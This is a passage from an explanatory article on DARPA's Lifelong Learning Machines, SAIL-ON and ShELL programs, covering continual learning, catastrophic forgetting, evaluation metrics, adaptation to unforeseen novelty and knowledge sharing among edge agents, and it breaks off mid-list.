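# DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program and its relatives SAIL-ON and ShELL

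## How Lifelong Learning Machines tried to keep AI learning after deployment

Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) was a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. It focused on lifelong (or continual) learning, in which an AI system learns a series of tasks over its working life, including after deployment. DARPA announced L2M in March 2017 and presented its research teams in May 2018. In February 2019 it announced a related program, SAIL-ON, for systems that cope with sudden changes their designers did not foresee. Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL) followed in June 2021, for groups of agents that share what each has learned. Together, the three programs spanned 2017 to 2023.

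A DARPA program manager sets a program's goals, chooses whom to fund and steers the work. The funded teams, which DARPA calls performers, do the research. L2M's first program manager was Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist who had long been interested in how living things learn. A team from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory designed the tests and measured the performers' systems.

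### The frozen model

In 2017, developers usually built an AI system by training a model on a large dataset, freezing it and deploying it. Such a model can fail in situations its training did not cover, and it will repeat the mistake because it does not learn from use. Fixing it meant withdrawing the system, retraining it with new data and deploying it again. "This approach is just not scalable," Siegelmann said in DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017). She argued that programmers cannot list every surprise in advance. In slides for DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021), Praveen Pilly of HRL Laboratories, which worked on the program, showed the cycle for a self-driving car, in which the car logs what went wrong, engineers retrain and retest the base model, and the update arrives several weeks later.

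Retraining can also make a neural network abruptly lose an earlier skill, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described as early as 1989. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of an agent that learns tennis and then badminton. The network keeps both skills in the same set of numerical weights. Practicing badminton shifts those weights to reduce badminton errors, and ordinary training has no term that protects the values tennis depended on, so the agent's tennis may collapse. Engineers can avoid this by retraining on all the old data together with the new, but then they have to store all the old data and pay for the whole training run each time.

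Tennis and badminton also have a good deal in common, so learning one could help with the other. Forward transfer is when an agent that knows tennis plays better badminton before practicing it. Backward transfer is when practicing badminton then improves its tennis. A lifelong learner should show both, and avoiding forgetting is only the minimum. Retaining old skills conflicts with learning new ones, because a network whose weights hardly change will remember tennis but never learn badminton. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma.

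### What DARPA asked for

DARPA wanted a more radical change than better retraining. According to FedScoop's *DARPA wants to teach machines to handle new situations like ‘biological systems’*, its solicitation excluded incremental improvements and gave military reasons for the work: supply, logistics and visual recognition all involve details that nobody can specify beforehand, and taking a system offline may disrupt a mission. Siegelmann saw the problem as one of computing in general. Computers since Alan Turing's theoretical machines of the 1930s had run programs that stay fixed during execution, and she said L2M "calls for a new computing paradigm."

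In *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, a set of slides for a DARPA summit, Siegelmann contrasted Turing machines, whose input changes only their output, with "super-Turing" machines, whose input changes the program itself. The term remained in the name of one L2M system, but it had little bearing on the evaluations, where the systems were mostly neural networks in simulators and no metric tested for a new kind of computation.

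According to the same slides, an L2M system should learn during execution, apply old skills to new situations without losing them, perceive selectively according to its goal, and regulate when to learn and when to stay stable. It should also remain safe while it changes. The 2017 announcement gave safety a prominent place, calling for ways to monitor a learning system, limit how far it can adapt, and intervene when necessary. But none of the five main metrics that the program settled on measures whether a system stayed within its limits.

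DARPA planned L2M as a four-year program with two technical areas. One covered complete learning systems and their components, and the other covered learning mechanisms in living organisms that might translate into algorithms. DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) describes several projects that drew on biology. A team at the University of California, Irvine planned to study how the hippocampus and cortex divide the work of memory. Tufts University looked to regeneration in animals such as salamanders as a model for robots that could alter their own structure, and the University of Wyoming looked to how brains retrieve and revise memories according to context.

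By March 2019 L2M was supporting 30 performer groups through grants and contracts of varying size, according to DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019). For example, SAM Daily's *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* (2018) lists a $1,066,830 contract with the research institute SRI International, with an option for a further $1,097,750.

DARPA's showpiece in 2019 was a robotic limb with animal-like tendons, built by Francisco Valero-Cuevas and colleagues at the University of Southern California. After the limb made random movements for five minutes, its algorithm used them to learn a walking task without a prior model of the limb. The limb could also recover when something disturbed its balance. Learning quickly from little experience was a goal of L2M, but the demonstration involved only one skill, so it did not show whether the system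 could solve the harder problem of adding skills without losing earlier ones.

By October 2021, the program was in its second phase, with Ted Senator as program manager. Five "system groups" were assembling components from many laboratories into complete learning systems. HRL's group alone combined eleven components from eight institutions.

### Measuring a lifetime of learning

The five groups worked in five different simulated worlds, among them a driving simulator, photorealistic houses and the strategy game StarCraft II. A StarCraft score and a driving score have no common unit, so the evaluation team could not simply rank the systems, and did not try to. It asked whether each system met three conditions, which Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, treat as jointly defining lifelong learning:

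- Continuous learning: the system learns a changing stream of tasks, new and recurring, and consolidates what it learns.
- Transfer and adaptation: it gets better on average at the next task it meets, whether that task is new or familiar, and keeps performing through rapid changes in the current one.
- Scalability: it can go on like this for an arbitrarily long lifetime with limited memory and time.

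A test run, or "lifetime", alternates learning blocks with evaluation blocks. In a learning block, the agent practices one task and updates itself. In an evaluation block, the testers switch learning off and test the agent on all the tasks, including any it has not yet practiced. They repeat the lifetime with the tasks in different orders because the results of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) vary widely from run to run. Baker and colleagues recommend at least 11 lifetimes and suspect even this is too few. In a "condensed" scenario, each task variant gets one long learning block. A "dispersed" scenario splits the same amount of practice into three shorter blocks, with other tasks in between.

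A made-up run with the two racket sports shows how the metrics work. The scores range from 1 to 101, as New and colleagues recommend.

| Evaluation block | Tennis | Badminton |
|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 10 | 10 |
| After learning tennis | 60 | 15 |
| After learning badminton | 48 | 70 |

For both kinds of transfer, New and colleagues use a contrast between a later score *a* and an earlier score *b*:

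Contrast(*a*, *b*) = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Forward transfer from tennis to badminton is the contrast of the badminton scores after and before the agent learned tennis: (15 − 10) / (15 + 10) = 0.20. Positive values count as transfer and negative values as interference. Testers can compute forward transfer only once for each ordered pair of tasks, because a task is new to the agent only once. Backward transfer from badminton to tennis compares the tennis scores after and before the badminton block: (48 − 60) / (48 + 60) = −0.11, so learning badminton made the agent worse at tennis.

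Performance maintenance is the mean difference between a task's later evaluation scores and its score right after its most recent learning block. A negative value means forgetting. This run has only one difference, 48 − 60 = −12. The metric overlaps with backward transfer, which measures one step at a time, but in a longer run performance maintenance would show a decline in tennis scores over many intervening tasks.

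The remaining two metrics need a yardstick, the single-task expert: an agent of the same kind that practices one task only. Relative performance divides the learner's total score over all its practice at a task by the expert's total over the same amount of practice. If the learner collects 4,800 points over 100 badminton games and the expert 4,000, the ratio is 1.2. Sample efficiency multiplies two ratios, one for how high performance rises before it levels off and one for how soon:

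Sample efficiency = (learner's plateau / expert's plateau) × (expert's time to plateau / learner's time to plateau)

A learner that levels off at 72 after 60 games, against an expert that reaches 80 after 90 games, gets (72/80) × (90/60) = 1.35. The learner ends up slightly worse than the expert but levels off much sooner. For both metrics, a value above 1 favors the lifelong learner, and the lifetime value is the mean over the tasks.

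The invented agent passes on forward transfer and, for badminton, on relative performance and sample efficiency, but it fails on maintenance and backward transfer. An average of the five would hide that it is getting worse at tennis. Real systems also did well on some metrics and poorly on others. A group led by the University of Pennsylvania compared two methods for recognizing household objects. One scored 3.40 on sample efficiency and −20.81 on maintenance. The other scored only 1.61 on sample efficiency but forgot almost nothing, with −0.44 on maintenance, and the group chose to develop that one. Across the program's results, Baker and colleagues found practically no correlation between performance maintenance and forward transfer (0.06). The strongest correlation, between forward transfer and relative performance, was only 0.45.

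The scheme was weakest on scalability. Comparing a system with a single-task expert only indirectly tests whether the system could run for years on limited hardware, and the evaluation team chose not to score the use of computing resources. In a rough side calculation, early versions of the systems took 1.27 to 2.53 times as long as single-task experts to process one learning experience.

### Driving, searching and fighting

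The table gives average results from three of the five case studies in Baker and colleagues. They report transfer as a plain ratio of the later score to the earlier one, so that the threshold for transfer is 1 instead of 0. (The invented forward transfer of 0.20 would appear here as 15/10 = 1.5.)

| System | Performance maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
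|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HRL driving, condensed | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| HRL driving, dispersed | −2.21 | 10.71 | 1.10 | 1.85 | 6.25 |
| Pennsylvania object search, first version | −60.1 | 0.89 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Pennsylvania object search, last version | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| SRI StarCraft II, condensed | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 16.18 |
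| SRI StarCraft II, alternating | −6.13 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 5.89 |

HRL's system performed three driving tasks in the CARLA simulator (car, motorcycle, and motorcycle in the opposite lane), each in clear weather and in rain. The agent earned reward for progress and speed within its lane and lost reward for collisions. Its relative performance is the most impressive figure in the table. Over the same amount of practice, it collected about two and a half times the reward of single-task experts with the same architecture and starting point. The tenfold forward transfer deserves less weight because a ratio depends heavily on the starting score. A rise from 2 to 20 on a 101-point scale would also be tenfold.

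Forgetting in the condensed runs was too small to distinguish from zero. The dispersed runs did show forgetting, and the HRL group suspected a component meant to prevent it, which penalized changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. When learning blocks are short, the agent still drives badly at the end of the first one, so the penalty preserves bad driving. The group cut the penalty to a tenth of its strength and ran 15 matched lifetimes. Performance maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26 (just short of statistical significance) and relative performance from 1.57 to 2.07, while sample efficiency fell by half. Protection against forgetting therefore needs tuning to how well the agent has learned the protected task, and a deployed system would have to do that tuning without knowing which tasks lie ahead.

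The Pennsylvania group had less success. Its simulated robot searched scanned homes for a chair, a cabinet or a sink, using only camera images. The first version added an internal reward signal, which the group hypothesized would help the agent reuse knowledge, but the agent forgot catastrophically. The group then switched to a method that builds each task's policy from shared components, which raised average maintenance from −60.1 to −14.0. Tuning that method against forgetting raised it to 4.4, but the agent still collected only 88 percent as much reward as agents trained on each search alone. The group attributed the weak results to the realism of the environment, since the same method had done better in earlier published experiments.

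SRI's agent played small StarCraft II scenarios that involved gathering minerals and fighting two kinds of enemy. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent for Real-Time Strategy* (Sur, Faber and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent's cycle of "wake" and "sleep". During wake, an ordinary reinforcement learner practices the current task, at first taking most of its actions from an older, consolidated policy. During sleep, the system trains the consolidated policy on a mix of recent experience and replayed or generated memories of earlier tasks.

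Replay was supposed to prevent forgetting, but the results were poor. In the condensed scenario, an ordinary single-task learner scored −3.41 on maintenance, and an intermediate version of SRI's system did worse, at −5.68. The average improved to −0.53 when the group used a statistical detector of changes in the environment to trigger sleep instead of a fixed schedule, though the margin of error was wide. The positive forward transfer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the six task variants were combat, and SRI expected even a single-task learner to get a head start from one fight to the next.

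Across all five groups, 13 of 18 tested configurations passed on forward transfer and only three on performance maintenance. Baker and colleagues give two totals for all the metrics together, 52 passes out of 90 in their text and 45 out of 85 in a caption, both somewhat over half. They concede that passing required perfection. Any average loss counts as failure, so HRL's −0.24 fails just as Pennsylvania's −60.1 does. Still, by this standard the systems did worst on retention, the problem DARPA had started from.

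These runs were all far shorter than a working lifetime. The case studies had about three tasks each, run in simulation in an order the testers fixed in advance. The evaluation team had wanted to measure whether agents recover faster from changes as they gain experience, which is close to what Siegelmann meant by a machine that improves in use. The team dropped this metric, partly because the scores were too noisy and partly because some systems never regained their earlier performance.

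## How SAIL-ON tested AI on changes its designers could not foresee

SAIL-ON focused entirely on how AI systems recover from sudden change, which L2M's evaluation team gave up on measuring. The program ran from 2019 to 2023 under Ted Senator, who by 2021 was also managing L2M. "Imagine if the rules for chess were changed mid-game," Senator said in DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019). The board might grow, rooks might start to move like bishops, or the aim might become capturing all the opponent's pawns. A person would soon notice and change plans, but a chess program would keep playing by the old rules.

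### No time to retrain

An L2M agent got long blocks of practice at each new task, but Senator argued that an agent in the field may get only a few attempts. Developers of self-driving cars deal with rare events by collecting data over tens of millions of miles, on roads with known rules. Senator thought collecting similar data would be impractical for military vehicles that drive off-road in hostile territory, let alone for systems in the air or at sea. Such a machine would have to recognize that the world has changed, characterize the change, adapt its response, and update its model of the world, all on its own.

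DARPA's solicitation for the program, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as a situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. An open world is a setting where such situations can arise. The solicitation also reviews earlier approaches and finds each inadequate. Expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, were brittle and expensive to keep up to date. Transfer learning reuses old knowledge for a new task, but engineers have to set it up before deployment. Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned from enormous numbers of games whose rules never changed.

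DARPA asked the teams to develop scientific principles for describing and quantifying novelty, build AI systems that act effectively in open worlds, and demonstrate those systems in several domains, including a military one.

### Hiding the changes from the designers

Researchers who wanted to test an agent on novelty had usually invented the novelty themselves, which makes the test too easy. A designer who knows that gravity will change can give the agent a gravity setting to adjust, and the agent will then seem to cope with the unexpected. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how SAIL-ON avoided this problem by separating the agents' designers from the evaluators. Ten teams designed agents, and six evaluation teams built the test domains and kept the test novelties secret from the designers.

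The evaluation teams wrote "novelty generators", software that inserts changes into an existing game or task. DARPA preferred generators with unpredictable output to ones that pick from a long fixed list. The domains included Angry Birds, Monopoly, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), and recognizing images and human activities. Each agent had to work in several domains, so a team could not succeed by building its knowledge of one game into the agent. By the end of the program, DARPA required every agent to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and a separate military one.

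Holder and colleagues concede that the secrecy makes results difficult for peer reviewers to verify, though they consider it essential. A reviewer who cannot see how the evaluators produced the changes cannot easily judge whether they were hard, or whether they really fell outside what the designers had prepared for. The account also comes from insiders, since Holder's co-authors include Senator and Bryan Loyall, whose team built one of the agents.

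### Eight types of novelty

The program sorted novelties into a hierarchy to cover more than a few convenient changes. The teams revised the hierarchy several times, and the final version has eight types in three categories.

| Category | Types | Examples from chess |
|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects, agents, actions | Objects: the board gains columns |
| Multiple entities | Relations, interactions | Relations: rooks and bishops swap starting positions. Interactions: capturing an opponent's piece also removes the agent's own piece |
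| Complex phenomena | Environment, goals, events | Events: captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

"Agents" here means other actors, such as the opponent, and "actions" and "goals" are also theirs or the game's.

The hierarchy classifies a change by where in the world it occurs, which is a poor guide to how much it matters. *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, instead classifies changes by their effect on a particular agent, so the same change can fall into different categories for different agents. Their team at Tufts University built an agent for a Minecraft-like world, where the task is to craft a pogo stick. Suppose a new character, a supplier, appears. If the supplier holds an ingredient that the agent can no longer get elsewhere, the novelty is prohibitive, because no plan will work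 until the agent takes the supplier into account. If the supplier only offers a shortcut, the novelty is beneficial, and if dealing with the supplier gains the agent nothing, it is a nuisance. An obstructive novelty makes one of the agent's actions fail, which matters only if the plan needs that action.

### One trial, from normal play to recovery

In an Angry Birds trial, the player destroys pigs by shooting birds from a slingshot. The SAIL-ON agent and a baseline agent, a strong player with no means of handling novelty, have both already learned to play normal levels. They begin the trial with more normal levels. Then, without announcement, gravity becomes stronger and stays that way for the rest of the trial. Shots fall short, and both agents pass fewer levels. The baseline agent keeps missing. The SAIL-ON agent should report that something has changed, and its pass rate should climb back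 to the old level or above it. The evaluators run many such trials, introducing the change at different points. They score the agent throughout, including while it is adapting, whereas L2M's testers switched learning off before scoring.

Three measures cover detection: the share of trials in which the agent correctly detects the change, the false-positive rate, and the delay, which is the number of levels between the change and the alarm. If an agent raises the alarm too early in two of ten trials, never raises it in one, and raises it only after the change in the other seven, its share of correctly detected trials is 0.7 and its false-positive rate is 0.2. The delay counts only correctly detected trials, so an agent that misses most changes can still have a short delay.

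Two further measures cover the reaction. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent with the baseline agent before the change, and performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after it:

NRP = agent's score after / baseline's score before

PTI = agent's score after / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

If the baseline agent passes 80 percent of levels before the change and 30 percent after it, and the SAIL-ON agent passes 60 percent after it, then NRP = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The SAIL-ON agent performs at three quarters of the baseline agent's level before the change. PTI = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67, where 0.5 would mean no advantage over the baseline.

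Either number can mislead by itself. For example, the baseline agent and the SAIL-ON agent might both pass 80 percent of levels before a change. If the change is so severe that the baseline agent then passes 1 percent and the SAIL-ON agent 4 percent, PTI is 0.80, but NRP is only 0.05. If the change is harmless and both agents still pass 80 percent, NRP is 1, but PTI is only 0.5 because there was no loss in performance to recover from.

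Even together, the two measures do not show that an agent adapted, because an agent that passed 60 percent of levels both before and after the change would also get 0.75 and 0.67. So the evaluators also computed both measures over the first tenth of the levels after the change, and PTI over the last tenth. An agent that adapts should gain on the baseline from the first tenth to the last, while an agent that the change never affected should show no such gain.

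### How HYDRA repairs its model

HYDRA, one of the SAIL-ON agents, plans with an explicit model of its world and edits the model when its predictions fail. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, tested it in three domains. The simplest is a three-dimensional version of CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart in four directions to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. HYDRA's model of this world consists of equations of motion with named quantities, such as the mass of the cart, the length of the pole and the strength of gravity. It works in a cycle:

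1. The agent uses the model to find a series of pushes that should keep the pole up. It carries them out and records how the cart and pole move.
2. It simulates the same pushes in the model and compares the predicted positions with the recorded ones.
3. If they differ too much, it searches for a repair. Each candidate repair raises or lowers quantities in fixed steps (1 for the cart's mass, 0.1 for the pole's length). The agent simulates the same pushes again with the altered model and checks whether the predictions now fit the record. It prefers repairs that fit well and change little.
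4. When the mismatch falls below a threshold, it stops searching and plans with the repaired model.

The mismatch in step 2 is a weighted average of the distances *d* between predicted and recorded states over the *n* steps of the record:

*C* = (1/*n*) × Σ γ^*i* *d*_*i*

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less. Small sensor and rounding errors build up over time, and without this discount they could look like a change in the world. The designers set the threshold by hand, at 0.009 for CartPole.

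In the main experiment, the cart became ten times heavier after seven normal episodes. HYDRA's performance fell to about 40 percent of the maximum, then returned to about 100 percent in as few as six episodes. One repair it found added 9 to the cart's original mass of 1, which gave the correct mass and reduced the mismatch to 0.0068. A deep Q-network (DQN), a standard neural network for reinforcement learning, fell to about 20 percent and had reached only about 40 percent after 300 episodes of further learning. HYDRA needed to change only one number in its model, while the DQN's knowledge is spread over all its weights, which also causes catastrophic forgetting.

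This is a very large difference, but the test favored HYDRA. Mohan and colleagues chose published novelties that they expected it to handle. The agent did not know that the cart would become heavier, but its designers had included the cart's mass among the quantities it could adjust. Results elsewhere were more mixed. In Angry Birds, where its model is much rougher, HYDRA needed about 20 episodes to recover from stronger gravity. In a Minecraft world where trees began to yield more wood, it updated its model after one episode and took advantage of the change, raising its average score from about 10,000 to 15,000. The group lists eight kinds of novelty, slightly different from the program's final eight, and reports both detection and adaptation for only two of them, new attributes of known objects and global changes such as gravity.

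Results on hidden changes are more relevant to DARPA's question. Goel and colleagues report that their agent completed its tasks efficiently despite "concealed novelties", which a separate evaluation team had hidden from them. In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that, like HYDRA, looks for small changes to its model of the world. It does this by rewriting parts of a computer program. They report that it returned to its earlier performance or better, both in a formal external evaluation and in their own demonstrations. But Holder and colleagues summarize the program's three major evaluations without giving scores, so it is unclear from their account how large the gains were across all ten teams.

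### People and agents facing the same changes

One of the evaluation teams did publish a detailed comparison of agents with human players, *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024). The team created one Angry Birds novelty for each of the eight types and combined each novelty with five physical tasks, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig. They tested 11 agents and 47 people, none of whom were experienced players.

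The table shows the percentage of levels passed late in the trial, after players had time to adapt. DQN Adapt, one of the two best agents, combines a deep Q-network with an add-on for adapting to novelty. The last column shows the same kind of network without the add-on or any further learning.

| Novelty type | Change | People | DQN Adapt | Frozen DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new color | 95 | 79 | 65 |
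| Agents | A fan blows objects sideways | 85 | 73 | 6 |
| Actions | An updraft becomes stronger | 78 | 56 | 7 |
| Relations | The slingshot moves to the other side | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69 | 75 | 10 |
| Environments | Gravity is inverted | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| Goals | The updraft becomes a downdraft | 78 | 45 | 7 |
| Events | A storm follows the first bird | 76 | 21 | 27 |

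The add-on clearly worked for some changes. With the fan, it raised the pass rate from 6 to 73 percent. With the magnetic objects, the agent ended up ahead of the people. But the agents had 40 levels after each change while people had only four, and over the first four the agents did worse than people even with the magnetic objects. The testers also gave the learning agents an advantage by telling them when the change began.

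The zeros occurred because the agent aimed with a ready-made trajectory planner that assumed normal gravity and a slingshot on the left, and it could not alter the planner. HYDRA is similarly limited because it can adjust only the quantities on its list. Both agents could adapt only the parts that their designers had left open to change, however general their learning methods were.

People correctly detected 96 percent of the changes, usually on the first changed level. Datalab, a hand-programmed agent that had to detect changes unaided, detected 27 to 65 percent, depending on the type of novelty. This is poor, since the testers had designed the levels so that the old solution stopped working. An agent only had to notice that it was suddenly failing, though this is harder for an agent that often fails normal levels too.

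These results are about the agents of that time. The 11 agents were small reinforcement learners, hand-programmed players, a simple search agent and one that shot at random; none was a large language model. A later paper, *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), concerns adaptation to novelty in agents that operate a computer through its command line.

### Adapting without noticing

Senator's four steps in 2019 began with recognizing and characterizing the change. After three evaluations, Holder and colleagues concluded that performance after a change does not depend directly on detecting it accurately. For example, HYDRA mistook a new orange bird in Angry Birds for a familiar red one and reported no change, but it could still play the level. When the updraft became stronger in NovPhy's simplest task, human players did equally well whether or not they had noticed, probably because a slightly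 different aim was enough. In three other combinations of task and novelty, however, people who took longer to notice the change also tended to adapt less well.

Some agents did not need to adapt, because their methods did not depend on the details that changed. Holder and colleagues call these agents robust. When Mohan and colleagues doubled gravity in CartPole, HYDRA kept balancing the pole without attempting a repair. At four times normal gravity, it attempted one in only 30 percent of trials and still performed well. At eight times, the pole became uncontrollable and no repair helped. An agent that is robust to most changes may do better to work on its task than to use its few attempts looking for novelty. Holder and colleagues describe this as a trade-off every agent has to make.

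In the last phase, agents had to describe each novelty in terms of the hierarchy, and Holder and colleagues found that the ability to characterize novelties did not significantly improve adaptation. This is harder to interpret because HYDRA adapts by characterizing what has changed, for example that the cart is 9 units heavier. Agents may benefit from a description they can plan with, but gain little from knowing that a change belongs under "objects" or "events".

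The lessons also differ between games and recognition tasks. An agent in a game can test a guess by acting on it, but an image classifier that is given an image of an unknown kind of animal cannot experiment and needs labels from an outside source.

The program fell short of one of its scientific aims, a theory of novelty with measures of how difficult each change is for an AI system. Holder and colleagues report that there is still no clear way to determine a task's difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends so heavily on the agent. Without one, the same NRP of 0.75 may reflect very different achievements in Monopoly and Angry Birds.

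## How ShELL agents share what each has learned

In L2M and SAIL-ON, each agent learned only from its own experience. If an army sent out a hundred robots that learned this way and one of them learned to cross ice, the other 99 would each have to learn it from scratch. ShELL researchers looked for ways for agents to share what they learned. DARPA issued its notice, *Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL)*, on June 28, 2021, and gave researchers four weeks to respond.

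### Many agents with little power

Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ShELL program* reprints much of the solicitation. DARPA objected that lifelong-learning research assumed a single agent, and that its algorithms typically needed server farms or other powerful hardware. DARPA wanted large numbers of agents that would start out identical but learn different things as they met different conditions after deployment. They would run on edge devices, which are small computers near the sensors with limited power, memory and communication.

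Researchers therefore had to work out what knowledge agents should share or ignore, when and how to share it, and how to do this within the devices' limits. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers ask for artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* (2021), DARPA also distinguished ShELL from projects in which machines cooperate on a common task. A ShELL agent earns its reward on its own tasks, so another agent's knowledge is useful to it only if it helps with those tasks.

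ShELL was an Artificial Intelligence Exploration effort, a small and fast form of DARPA funding. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI That Can Learn From Others' Experiences* reports funding of up to $300,000 for a six-month feasibility study, then up to $700,000 for a 12-month proof of concept. DARPA aimed to make the awards within three months of the announcement. The cap of $1 million per proposal was less than half of what SRI's L2M contract could pay with its option. The aerospace company Aurora was one performer and worked with a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Aurora Flight Sciences' *Program aims to develop lifelong learning agents that share knowledge*. With this much money and time, teams could show that an idea worked in simulation or on standard datasets, but could hardly test it on fielded machines.

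### What an agent can send

Agents can share raw data, task descriptions, model parameters or symbols. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024), a perspective paper on the field that ShELL started, compares these options. In general, the more an agent computes before sharing, the less it has to send.

Raw data needs little preparation, and agents with quite different models can use it, but sending it takes a lot of bandwidth and exposes whatever the sensors recorded. Parameters are the result of learning, so they are far more compact and the data can stay where it is, but the receiver needs a compatible model. A task description, such as a label or a few statistics, is tiny. It cannot teach a task by itself, but it lets agents find out which of them has learned what. Symbols, such as a rule in words, could carry the most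 information in the fewest bytes, provided the agents already have a common language.

The table shows the size differences for an average image-recognition task. The sizes are taken or calculated from figures in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2023). The mask is for a slightly different network from the other entries.

| What the agent sends for one task | Approximate size |
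|---|---|
| All training images, uncompressed | 5,400 MB |
| All the weights of the network | 92 MB |
| A mask that switches each weight on or off | 3 MB |
| A small task-specific module and a summary of the task | 0.8 MB |

*Distributed Continual Learning* (Le, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared sharing data, whole models and small modules. Here too, sharing modules gave the best performance, and it required the least communication. Combining several kinds of sharing could improve performance further.

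Agents also need a rule for when to share. An agent can broadcast everything it learns so that the others get it immediately, but the traffic grows quickly with the number of agents, and much of it may be redundant. Agents can instead request knowledge when they need it. This uses less bandwidth, but an agent must be able to specify what it needs, and it may never receive useful knowledge that it did not request.

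Federated learning, an older and commercially established method, also spreads learning over many devices. Suppose several hospitals want to train a model to read scans without pooling their patients' records. Each hospital computes changes to the model from its own records and sends only those changes to a central server, which merges them. The usual result is one model for one task. ShELL agents instead learn different tasks one after another, keep their own models and exchange knowledge without a central server, though some versions of federated learning also do without a server or handle several tasks.

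### How much a group gains

L2M's yardstick was a single-task expert. ShELL's is a baseline agent that is itself a lifelong learner but does not share. Researchers compare a group of *n* agents with it in two ways:

Performance advantage = group's score after a given time / single agent's score after the same time

Time advantage = single agent's time to reach a given score / group's time to reach it

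Suppose one agent needs 10 hours to learn each of ten tasks, or 100 hours in all. Ten agents working in parallel learn one task each in 10 hours and then spend 2 hours sharing what they learned, for a total of 12 hours. The time advantage is 100/12, or about 8.3. It falls short of 10 because of the time spent sharing. If sharing took 10 hours, the advantage would be 5.

The performance advantage depends on when testers measure it. After 12 hours, the group has mastered ten tasks and the single agent one, so the ratio is 10 if only mastered tasks count. After 100 hours, the single agent has caught up and the ratio is 1. Neither measure accounts for the extra machines. The group used 120 hours of machine time to learn what the single agent learned in 100.

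### SKILL: a common network with small modules

Ge and colleagues, most of them at the University of Southern California, call their version of the problem Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning (SKILL). Their agents learn to classify images as follows:

1. Every agent starts with the same "backbone", a large network that other researchers had already trained on everyday photographs. It turns an image into 2,048 numbers, and its weights never change.
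2. For each new task, an agent trains only a small "head", which turns those 2,048 numbers into a choice among the task's classes.
3. The agent also summarizes what the task's images look like, as 25 clusters in the space of those 2,048 numbers.
4. It broadcasts the head and the clusters to all the other agents, which store them.
5. When an agent later sees an image, it finds the nearest of all the stored clusters, loads the head for that task and classifies the image.

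A new head cannot damage an old one, which removes the usual cause of catastrophic forgetting. Step 5 can still go wrong, because each new task the agent stores gives it more tasks to confuse. For example, it assigned 11 of 18 test images from the cartoon *Dragon Ball* to a task about another cartoon, *One Piece*.

Ge and colleagues tested the method on 102 tasks with a total of 5,033 classes, ranging from flowers to rooms, with 51 agents learning two tasks each. After sharing, every agent could do all the tasks, with an average accuracy of 67 percent. A single agent that replayed stored images of earlier tasks reached 35 percent, and one that penalized changes to important weights reached 9 percent. An optional step, in which agents also adjust the backbone slightly for each task, raised SKILL's accuracy to 71 percent, but training took about 90 times as much computation, which is hard to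 justify on an edge device.

The group also reports a speedup of more than 99 percent of the ideal. It calculated this from counts of arithmetic operations, counting each transmitted byte as 1,000 operations, and the agents ran on desktop-grade graphics processors. Still, the conclusion that communication adds little to the agents' workload looks fairly safe. By the group's figures, even if each byte counted as a million operations, receiving all the modules would take an agent less computation than learning its own tasks.

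Their hopes for larger numbers of tasks are less convincing. They consider 500 tasks realistic, but the straight line they fitted to their results implies that agents would then pick the right task only about 35 percent of the time.

In the main experiment, the agents split up the work and collected the results, but no agent learned better because of another. Ge and colleagues separately tested a kind of forward transfer between agents, in which a new task starts from the weights of similar classes in an old one. With three training images per class, accuracy at recognizing indoor scenes rose from 52 to 71 percent, but accuracy for household and office products stayed at 60 percent.

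### Asking peers for masks

In *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (2023), Nath, Peridis and colleagues used on-demand sharing for agents that learn by trial and error. These agents also all have the same frozen backbone, but its weights are random. An agent learns a task by finding a mask that selects which weights to keep. If three of the weights are 0.5, −1.2 and 0.8 and the task's mask is 1, 0, 1, the network uses 0.5, 0 and 0.8. Each task has its own mask, so learning a new task doesn't change the old ones.

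When an agent changes tasks, or has worked alone for a set time, it consults the others:

1. It sends all reachable agents the label of its task and its current score.
2. Agents that know the task and score at least 10 percent higher reply with their scores.
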